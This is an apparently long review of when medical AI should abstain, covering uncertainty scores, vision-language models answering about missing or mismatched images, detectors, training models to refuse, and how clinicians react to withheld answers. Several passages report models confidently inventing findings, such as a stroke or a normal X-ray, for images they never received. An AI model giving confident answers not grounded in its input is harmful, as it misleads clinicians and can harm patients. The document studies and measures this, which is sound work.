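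Groups of networks looked better at flagging their errors than they were, because they made fewer errors overall. On the kidney cells, groups of three raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. Fewer errors lower the risk-coverage curve even if the confidence score is no better at picking out the errors that remain. A hospital still benefits from the extra accuracy, but it shouldn't expect better warnings from the group.

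Better calibration doesn't necessarily help either. A model is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model and an overconfident one that reports 0.9 plus a tenth of the true probability of being right, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.93. Both models rank their answers in the same order, so they detect errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82. But overconfidence matters if a hospital adopts a fixed threshold such as 0.8, because the overconfident model never reports less than 0.9 and so would never abstain. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the threshold from cases with known answers.

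Bungert and colleagues likewise found that no published score beat the simple one across the range of shifts. Averaging the probabilities over several runs with dropout gave the best overall results, but the improvement was small. On chest X-rays under acquisition shift, the AURC fell from 23.1% to 22.1%, and on skin lesions it didn't change. Dropout helped on artificially brightened X-rays but did harm on darkened ones, even though both are the same kind of shift. Another score beat all the others on new skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on those from Barcelona.

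Most work from 2025 and 2026 also finds that elaborate uncertainty scores rarely beat simple ones. In the Dutch mammography study, the measures that were simple to compute did at least as well as the more demanding ones. Sadib and colleagues based their rule on mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, but found that the highest class probability ranked errors better. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the margin led in every case but one. For one model at Stanford, checking whether the answer stayed the same when the image changed slightly did about as well (an AUROC of 0.616 against 0.607). *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and reaches the same conclusion about elaborate scores.

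Combining signals into one score can make that score less useful for finding errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on everyday pictures of animals and other objects. Highest class probability and entropy ranked the answers almost identically, so using both added nothing. Adding feature distance to them lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 0.923 to 0.881 and raised the AURC by 59%. This is a reason to give feature distance its own threshold, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with their two gates, instead of averaging it with confidence.

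Shin and Kim (2026) present the main challenge to the simple score in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Some changes in a network's features barely affect its highest class probability. The ruler, for example, moved a nevus far from the training images but left its probability at 0.88. Their method, CANARY, checks how typical the part of the features that barely affects the probability is of the predicted class. It matched or beat the highest class probability in 382 of 385 tests under shift, and its losses in the other three were negligible.

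CANARY's gains were largest where the simple score did badly. This may explain why *ShiftGuard*, where the simple score was already good, found no benefit from feature distance. A hospital could therefore estimate the likely gain from its existing validation data before adopting the method. However, Shin and Kim report their largest gains on everyday photographs, and the method still needs testing on medical scans, where many earlier scores failed to improve on the highest class probability.

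## Vision-language models given no image or the wrong one

Unlike a mammography AI, which can't run without a mammogram, a vision-language model can answer a question about a mammogram it never received. It is a general language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder converts an image into a series of numerical tokens, and a connecting layer translates them into the form the language model uses for text. The software usually places these tokens before the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole sequence. If the upload fails, the sequence is shorter but still contains the question, so the model can still write a fluent reply.

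The same can happen if a damaged file loads as a black rectangle or another patient's scan is attached by mistake. In each case, the answer looks as if it were based on the right image.

### Findings on images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models confidently answer questions about images they never received, which they call mirages. They sent models 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and a reply that did neither counted as a mirage.

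The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5). On average, more than 60% of their replies were mirages. When the researchers added a common instruction that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90% to 100% for most models.

The companies' chat apps flagged the missing image more often than their APIs did. But when a request to a chat app included the line "Number of attachments: 1", the app produced about as many mirages as the API. Hospital software that adds such a line automatically could therefore cause mirages whenever an attachment fails.

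Some of the replies would have been dangerous in a clinic. Asked about a missing brain MRI, Gemini 3 Pro described a large acute stroke. GPT-5 wrote a structured report for a missing chest X-ray, with no abnormal findings. Asked which tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invents by asking it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including chest X-rays, heart tracings and photographs of moles. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanomas. Every request falsely stated that it had one attachment, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it does so. A doctor will probably look at the skin again after an invented melanoma,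 but may not check an invented normal result.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, including some newer ones, with black or mismatched images instead of no image. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of these invalid inputs without any sign of doubt, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. The models were told to answer directly with no explanation, which discourages warnings. The judge read only the reply, so a model that accurately described the wrong image still counted as producing a mirage. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, but the problem clearly persists in the newer models.

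When Miah and colleagues asked the models to label the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, the rates fell sharply, to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. Several weaker models hardly improved, and one labelled every input as related.

### Why the answer's confidence doesn't reveal the fault

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer A from a question Q and an image V. A model that ignores the image can still do well if the question makes the answer predictable. The average penalty for ignoring the image is

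H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the entropy of the answer, first given only the question and then given the image as well. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time. The entropy is 0.47 bits before anyone looks at the image, so ignoring the image costs at most 0.47 bits per question. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could cost a full bit.

The training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training doesn't affect how the model should reply to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

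P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

Suppose a model is trained to answer "Which bone is broken in this wrist X-ray?" on X-rays of which 90% show a broken radius and 10% a broken scaphoid. When shown an X-ray, it gives the correct bone a probability of 0.98. With no X-ray, it gives the radius a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.88. A rule that abstains when confidence is below 0.8 would release this answer. This confidence reflects how common radius fractures are in the training data and contains no information about the patient's wrist.

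The averaging is an assumption, but it would explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to ask about images that show something noteworthy. It is also consistent with the poor performance of output triggers. Miah and colleagues sampled about ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This measure separated matching images from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.61. They also checked whether the answer changed when they reworded the question, which gave an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than chance.

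Confidence can also stay high when an image gradually becomes unreadable. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, started with images that the medical model MedGemma had diagnosed correctly and with low entropy. They added noise or blur in steps until the image was black, and let the model answer that it didn't know. They defined the breaking point as the step where MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. At that point, MedGemma still committed to a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Entropy did not reliably reflect the lost detail.

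The opposite fault also occurred. Ovis, a general model in the same study, chose "don't know" for all 2,930 undamaged photographs of the retina.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a model is using the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when the images were missing. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by an average of more than 10% on new questions from the same collection. It had learned shortcuts from the questions and answer options.

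A model's internal activity may contain a better signal. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that some mirages come from a false image represented inside the model and others from the wording of the question alone. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models that had been given an image. On radiology questions, the classifiers identified mirage-like answers with 72% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to at least 96% when a classifier could compare two matched answers, one of each kind. A hospital, however, has only one answer to judge and can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial models.

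Asadi and colleagues propose asking each question again without the image and withholding answers that don't change. They report that a system with such checks eliminated mirages in heart imaging without losing accuracy. However, if the model answers "normal" when it has no image, a simple version of this rule would withhold correct answers for many healthy patients. Removing the image can also test a confidence score before it is used.

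### Checking the image against the question

Miah and colleagues' detector is an input trigger that tests whether an image fits the question. It works in five steps:

1. **Pixel statistics.** The detector measures how much the brightness varies and stops nearly uniform images. It treats a missing image as a black one, so that stops here too.
2. **Domain routing.** CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, estimates whether the image is medical or an everyday picture. The last step uses this estimate.
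3. **Question-image alignment.** CLIP divides the image into patches and processes them through 32 layers. At each layer, the detector measures how similar each patch is to the question and averages the ten best matches. This average tends to rise in the later layers if the image fits the question and stay nearly flat if it doesn't.
4. **The model's own judgement.** The vision-language model labels the image as related, unrelated or blank and drafts an answer.
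5. **Decision.** A classifier combines these results and releases the draft only if it judges the image related.

The third step produces one score, a weighted sum of four numbers. For the question "which side of the heart border is obscured?", the numbers were:

| | Weight | Right image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the whole image to the question | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.072 |
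| Average patch match in the later layers | 0.25 | 0.171 | 0.157 |
| Later layers minus earlier layers | 0.15 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Slope across the layers | 0.10 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| **Score** | | **0.153** | **0.076** |

About 90% of the difference between the two scores comes from the first row, which doesn't involve tracking the layers. The larger results also suggest tracking is not essential. With the pixel check, whole-image similarity from another network, SigLIP, had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.880 for the layer-based score.

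The researchers tested the detector on 19,004 items from ten collections, five of them medical. Each question appeared once with its own image, once with another image from the same collection, once with an image from a different collection and once with a black image, so three quarters of the items were invalid. The published mirage rate is the number of invalid inputs that got through as a share of all items. The alignment score with fixed thresholds had a rate of 7.5%, so it let through one invalid input in ten. The full detector's rates of 5.9% to 7.2% correspond to 8% to 10% of invalid inputs.

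Even these figures are flattering, because a third of the invalid inputs were black images and the pixel check stopped every one. Of the real but mismatched images, the full detector let through 11% to 14%. It also refused between 19% and 36% of valid images, depending on the vision-language model:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs answered, plain prompt | 76% | 97% | 92% |
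| Invalid inputs answered, model labels the image first | 15% | 24% | 16% |
| Invalid inputs answered, full detector | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Valid images refused, full detector | 21% | 27% | 20% |

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 100 of them have a missing or mismatched image. At these rates, the detector would stop about 92 of the 100 but also refuse about 2,040 valid images, or 22 for each fault it catches. The pixel check alone would refuse about 80 valid images, based on its 0.8% false refusal rate in the test. It would catch every blank or missing image but no mismatched ones. Most hospitals could reasonably run the pixel check on every request, while the full detector makes sense only where mismatches are common or have very serious consequences.

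### Another patient's chest X-ray

The detector is weakest when the wrong image is the same kind as the correct one. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it accepted about 4% of images from a different collection and 20% of mismatched images from the same collection. In ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays, it accepted 266 of 400 mismatched X-rays (67%). The alignment score's AUROC on these X-rays was 0.497, which is chance level, and the model's own judgement did no better.

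A better detector of this type may not help much when the image belongs to another patient. If a doctor asks whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, any patient's chest X-ray fits the question. A model could read the X-ray perfectly and still give the wrong answer for the doctor's patient. Catching the mix-up requires a provenance rule that compares the patient's identity in the image header with the identity in the request.

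A model may give the same answer when it is shown a different patient's image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four models on ten sets of questions, replacing each image with the most similar one available. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The small drop doesn't prove that the models ignored the images, since two similar scans may often have the same correct answer, but it does mean that a mix-up could easily go unnoticed.

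Hospitals also cannot rely on vision-language models for simpler checks, such as whether an input shows the right body part in a plausible orientation. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on whether inputs were valid to read and found them unreliable. Several reported faults in normal inputs.

### Training a model to decline

If mirages arise because training never includes an invalid image, developers can add invalid images to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model to pick the right image for a question from five candidates. They then showed the model each of 3,000 questions four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The target response was the correct answer for the right image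 and a refusal for the other three.

They applied the method to ten open models, training some of them more than once. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of invalid inputs. Afterwards the range was 3% to 18%. Unlike the detector's published rates, these are shares of the invalid inputs only. The averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the improvement came from:

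| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid images refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A mismatched image of the same kind is again the hardest to catch. The share of valid images refused also varied, from 3.5% to 25%, across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. In a second run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3% but the model refused 44% of valid images. A developer therefore has to test each trained model, because a good result from one run doesn't guarantee another. Adjusting how readily a trained model begins a refusal can recover some of the lost answers.

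Further experiments showed that the invalid images in the training data caused the improvement. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, it still produced mirages on 77% of invalid inputs. Adding only black images fixed the problem for black images, but the model still produced mirages on 92% of wrong images. Training on valid images alone raised the overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%. A hospital or company that adapts a model to its own scans in the usual way, with only valid images, could therefore make this problem much worse.

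Detectors could match the trained Qwen model's mirage rate, but with fewer correct answers. In one comparison, the trained model and the untrained model with a SigLIP detector both had a mirage rate of 6%. They refused 29% and 26% of valid images, respectively, but the trained model answered 45% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the untrained model with the detector. Instructing the model to abstain when necessary reduced the mirage rate to 7% but led it to refuse 38% of valid images.

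An AI judge scored the replies in these experiments using descriptions of the images. People who checked a sample found that the judge counted too many replies as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. The invalid test images were of the same types as those in training. On an outside test with differently constructed mismatches, mirages fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the models learned more than the particular examples. As with the fixes for ReLU networks, usually only the developer can apply this one.

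### Stated confidence on real scans

Even when a vision-language model is given the right image, the hospital still needs to know when the answer is likely to be wrong. These models can output their confidence in words or as a rating, which a hospital could use as an output trigger for abstaining. The second version of *Radiology's Last Exam* tests how well this works.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced a test of difficult cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed 51% of the cases correctly, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

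The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new version, which has 200 cases. A model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The scoring amounts to Chow's rule with an abstention penalized half as much as an error, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. This is lenient for medicine, where the harm from a wrong diagnosis can far exceed the benefit of a right one.

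Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 AI models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate AI model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it scored below Claude Fable 5 once confidence was taken into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate measure of when to hand a case to a human. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone would therefore not get the one best at deferring.

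According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. The top commercial models made many of their errors with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would have let those errors through. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

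## What happens to the patient after the AI abstains

The workload estimates for mammography assume that radiologists read a deferred case as they would without an AI. That is realistic in St. Gallen or Utrecht, where two radiologists were already reading every mammogram, but elsewhere the nearest specialist may be in another town. A clinician who sees that the AI has withheld an answer may also decide differently from one who has no AI.

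### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes each year, but it has only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who may take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google Health developed an AI that could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

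For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied how nurses used this AI at 11 clinics. They watched screenings and interviewed the nurses during regular visits over eight months.

The AI rejected photographs below a set quality. This was more than a fifth of all the photographs it received, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Blurs and dark areas can hide parts of the eye that the AI needs to analyze.

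Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some tried to retake or edit the photographs. Retaking a photograph may solve the problem, but editing it can defeat the purpose of the check, because brightening a dark area doesn't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

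Referring patients with poor photographs to specialists could not have worked nationally in Thailand. If the country met its screening target and a fifth of the patients screened needed a specialist visit for this reason, that would be 540,000 visits a year, or 2,700 for each retinal specialist.

The researchers changed the process so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, instead of seeing every such patient in person (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A specialist can often read a photograph that the AI can't, so this spared some patients an unnecessary journey, though Beede doesn't say how many.

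In a larger Thai trial, specialists checked every photograph, including those the AI had accepted. The trial's paper, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports that 31.5% of the 7,651 patients received a referral. That figure combines patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or unusable photographs. Unless a clinic counts these groups separately, it can't tell how many of its referrals come from bad photographs.

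### Quality checks that are too strict or too lax

Rejection rates still vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of eye-screening AI in clinical use, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable, meaning too poor for a diagnosis. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reported only 4 ungradable photographs out of 1,996, all because of cataracts. Staff in that study used the same camera and lighting throughout, which the Thai clinics could not do.

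Some patients get no result because a photograph is missing. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) compared two products. IDx-DR, which requires two photographs of each eye, could not analyse 7.8% of patients. RetCAD, which accepts one to eight photographs per eye and can analyse a single eye, could not analyse 5.7%. Retaking photographs cannot help a person with only one eye meet IDx-DR's requirement.

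A high rejection rate may mean the check is too strict. In one study in the 2025 review, the AI rejected 36% of images as ungradable and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so at least 20% of all the images were good enough for the ophthalmologist but not for the AI.

An AI can also abstain too rarely, which is harder to notice. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes an AI that graded 682 of 686 eyes (99.4%) at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI rejected only 4 of those and gave a result for the other 46. To a clinic manager, this AI would look more efficient than the one in Thailand, because almost every patient leaves with a result.

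Patients with unusable photographs tend to have more eye disease. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (2025) compared patients at a specialist centre whose images ophthalmologists could measure with patients whose images they could not measure. In the first group, 1.2% had a detached retina and 1.5% had bleeding inside the eye, compared with 10.0% and 7.5% in the second. Both conditions can degrade the image. The percentages would be lower in routine screening, but the pattern makes it risky to treat "no result" as a minor technical fault and invite the patient back next year.

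Whether a second photograph helps depends on why the first was unusable. Better lighting helps if the room was dark, and drops that widen the pupil help if the pupil was small, but neither removes a cataract. Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose predicting which patients will need the drops, to make the first photograph more likely to be usable. If the cause is in the eye itself, the patient needs an examination.

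Accuracy figures can leave out the patients on whom the AI abstained. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, excluded ungradable images when measuring how well the AI detected disease. This is a fair test of the diagnostic model, but it doesn't show how many of the people who came for screening got a correct answer.

### Clinicians who see that an answer is missing

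When the AI abstains because its output is uncertain, the image is usually fine, and the clinician has to make the diagnosis without the AI's help. An experiment on 259 US clinicians, first released in 2025, tested whether clinicians in this situation perform as they would with no AI. Most were hospital doctors, and about a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a medical history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

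Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each case three scores from 0 to 100, one for each condition. Its average accuracy was 91% on 107 of the 135 scores and 10% on the other 28. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see a version that withheld those 28. They chose the 28 using the known diagnoses, so the experiment shows how people respond to a nearly ideal abstention rule.

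The table covers only the conditions that the AI got mostly wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

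Withholding the wrong scores restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy and prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians still missed 35% more needed treatments than they did with no AI, or 11 more for every 100 needed. They also missed 18% more diagnoses.

The wide intervals overstate the uncertainty about the differences, because the same clinicians worked with and without the AI. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

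Every clinician did the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the later misses with AI. The comparison between the two versions of the AI doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to one or the other, but it shows only that they missed about as many treatments with either.

### Why a blank can look like a "no"

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and heart failure. The AI gives pneumonia a score of 85 and COPD a score of 10, but withholds the score for heart failure. A clinician may take the blank to mean that the AI found no sign of heart failure, and treat only the pneumonia. The researchers suggest this explanation, and also that the conditions with scores come to mind more easily and so seem more likely.

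The clinicians who would see the abstaining version were told clearly what a missing score meant. Before they could continue, they had to choose the correct meaning from three options. The right answer was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. They also noticed the missing scores, at least to some extent, because they rated these cases as slightly harder than clinicians in the other two conditions did.

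Misreading the blanks as "no" doesn't explain everything, because it should also have led to fewer unneeded treatments than with no AI, and that rate stayed about the same. But the interval for that rate is so wide that a real fall could have gone undetected.

Familiarity with decision-support tools may help. Compared with no AI, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group also contained more doctors and more older clinicians, so the difference may not be due to experience with the tools.

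This experiment is most relevant to an AI that reports several findings and withholds some of them, as a chest X-ray model might. When a mammography AI withholds its only score, the radiologist sees no other scores beside the blank, and so has less reason to read it as a negative result.

The abstaining AI was still useful overall. On the conditions where it was mostly right and showed its scores, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83%. Weighting the two groups of conditions by their share of the 135 scores gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the wrong scores withheld. A real output trigger would do worse, because it would let some wrong scores through and withhold some right ones. The average also counts missed and unneeded treatments as equally bad, though they may not be equally bad for a patient who can't breathe.

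### Matching the message to the next step

"No result" doesn't tell a nurse or doctor what to do next. The right step depends on why the AI abstained:

| Reason for abstaining | Useful next step |
|---|---|
| Photograph too dark or blurred | Take another in better conditions |
| Pupil too small | Widen it with drops and take another |
| Cataract blocks the view | Refer the patient for an eye examination |
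| A required view is missing | Take the missing view |
| Hospital has not validated the scanner | Use the ordinary reading; another image from the same scanner won't help |
| Image usable, but the model is unsure | Read the image more closely, ask a colleague or order another test |

A system with separate input and output triggers records which rule stopped a case, and that gives much of the reason for the abstention. Combining the triggers into one score loses this information. But even a separate feature-distance rule can flag an image as unusual without identifying whether the cause is the scanner, a ruler in the image or a rare disease.

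The case for telling clinicians why the AI abstained rests on common sense so far. No experiment seems to have compared abstention messages with and without a reason and measured what clinicians did next. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine and concerns other parts of the message.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 difficult photographs on which an AI had deferred. The researchers had selected them so that the AI's own prediction was right half the time. For each photograph, the message either mentioned or omitted that the AI had deferred, and either showed or hid its prediction. Participants' accuracy was as follows, with the two figures in the right-hand column calculated from the published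 averages:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, possibly because they realised that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's prediction reduced their accuracy, and when the prediction was wrong, people who saw only that prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A hospital should therefore be wary of a message such as "model unsure, probably normal", which includes the doubtful answer with the abstention.

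Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same results with every task or level of expertise. The clinicians in the respiratory study also knew when the AI had withheld a score, but they missed more treatments. One difference is that the wildlife AI answered only one question, so people could not take a deferral to mean that it had ruled something out.

An abstention may also change how people treat the AI's later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions and an AI adviser. The AI always advised one group, but for the other it withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions and displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

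Among people who considered themselves financially expert, 53.3% switched if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it never had. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. The comparison group may explain part of the effect on the self-described experts. On two earlier decisions, that group's AI had recommended an alternative that was no better than a good choice they had already made, which could have annoyed confident people. If the effect carries over to medicine, abstaining could make experienced doctors more willing to follow the AI, which is useful only if the answers it gives are reliable.

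Wolczynski and colleagues told everyone in the abstaining group beforehand that the AI would advise when it judged that its advice would help. They did not test the same abstentions without that explanation, so we can't tell from their results whether the explanation mattered.

For an AI that reports several findings, a sensible first change would be to replace each blank with a line such as "Heart failure: not assessed, please check". The clinicians in the respiratory study had to show once, before they saw any of the AI's scores, that they understood this point. The new line would remind them while they were deciding on treatment, but nobody has yet tested whether it would reduce missed treatments.

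## How to validate an abstention rule

A hospital can test an abstention rule on stored cases with known answers before the rule affects any patient. The work has an order:

1. List the faults to expect, such as a new scanner, a software upgrade or another patient's scan.
2. Build a separate test set for each fault, plus one of ordinary cases.
3. Fix every threshold on other cases before opening the test sets.
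4. Report the errors caught, the errors left and the cases deferred, for each trigger alone and for both together.
5. Run the AI and its triggers silently on site, recording their results without letting anyone act on them.
6. Repeat the relevant tests after any change to the equipment.

### A test set for each fault

| Fault | Test set |
|---|---|
| New scanner | Images from a make or model that played no part in training the AI or setting its thresholds |
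| Software upgrade | Images from one machine before and after the upgrade |
| New hospital | Images from a site that supplied no training data |
| Corrupted image | Good images with added blur, noise or missing slices, and real images that staff rejected |
| Missing image | Requests with no attachment or a black image |
| Mismatched image | Another patient's scan of the same type, and scans of other types |
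| Ordinary hard cases | Consecutive exams from validated machines |

The ordinary cases in the test set should be consecutive, because a hand-picked set of difficult cases would have an unrealistic error rate. No patient should have images in both the test set and the set used to choose thresholds. Artificially damaged images are easy to produce but cover only the faults that somebody thought of, so the test set should also include real rejected images.

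The hospital may need the developer's help with the first row, because if the developer used images from a "new" scanner to set up the feature-distance rule, the test will make that rule look better than it is.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues show how to validate an abstention rule in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, 20 centres and 21 kinds of ultrasound machine. They kept two hospitals out of the training data in one experiment and 15 machines in another. A third test used new patients from the same centres and machines as the training data.

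### Ten thousand exams and two gates

Suppose an AI misreads 4% of exams from known scanners and 20% from a new one. An input gate based on feature distance flags 5% of the exams from known scanners and 90% of those from the new one. Within each group, it flags correct and incorrect readings at the same rate, so it catches 5% of the errors on known scanners and 90% of the errors on the new one.

An output gate defers the 10% of exams with the lowest confidence. It catches half of the errors on known scanners. On the new scanner, where the AI makes its errors with high confidence, it catches only 10%, no better than deferring 10% of exams at random.

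The table gives results for two shares of exams from the new scanner. The rows for both gates assume that the gates work independently on each scanner and that the output gate defers a tenth of the exams from each.

| | Exams deferred | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among answered exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New scanner supplies 5% of exams** | | | | |
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 480 | 4.8% |
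| Input gate | 925 | 109 | 371 | 4.1% |
| Output gate | 1,000 | 200 | 280 | 3.1% |
| Both gates | about 1,830 | about 290 | about 190 | 2.3% |
| **New scanner supplies 40% of exams** | | | | |
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 1,040 | 10.4% |
| Input gate | 3,900 | 732 | 308 | 5.0% |
| Output gate | 1,000 | 200 | 840 | 9.3% |
| Both gates | 4,510 | 854 | 186 | 3.4% |

The output gate catches almost twice as many errors as the input gate when the new scanner is rare, but the input gate catches more than three times as many when the scanner is common. They catch the same number when about 10% of exams come from the new scanner.

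The output gate catches 200 errors in both cases because half of 4% and a tenth of 20% are both 2% of exams. A hospital that tracked only the number of errors caught would see no change as the new scanner came into use, even though the number of remaining errors rose from 280 to 840.

The comparison at 40% somewhat favors the input gate, because that gate defers almost four times as many exams. The hospital could lower the uncertainty threshold until the output gate also deferred 3,900 exams. The extra 2,900 deferrals would have to include 532 of the 840 remaining errors to match the input gate. Choosing them at random would catch about 270. A report should therefore compare triggers at the same number of deferred cases as well as at their chosen thresholds.

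It should also include the simplest alternative, a provenance rule, which would defer exactly the exams from the new scanner if the headers are correct. If that scanner produces 5% of exams, the rule would defer 500 exams and catch 100 errors, nearly as many as the input gate catches by deferring 925.

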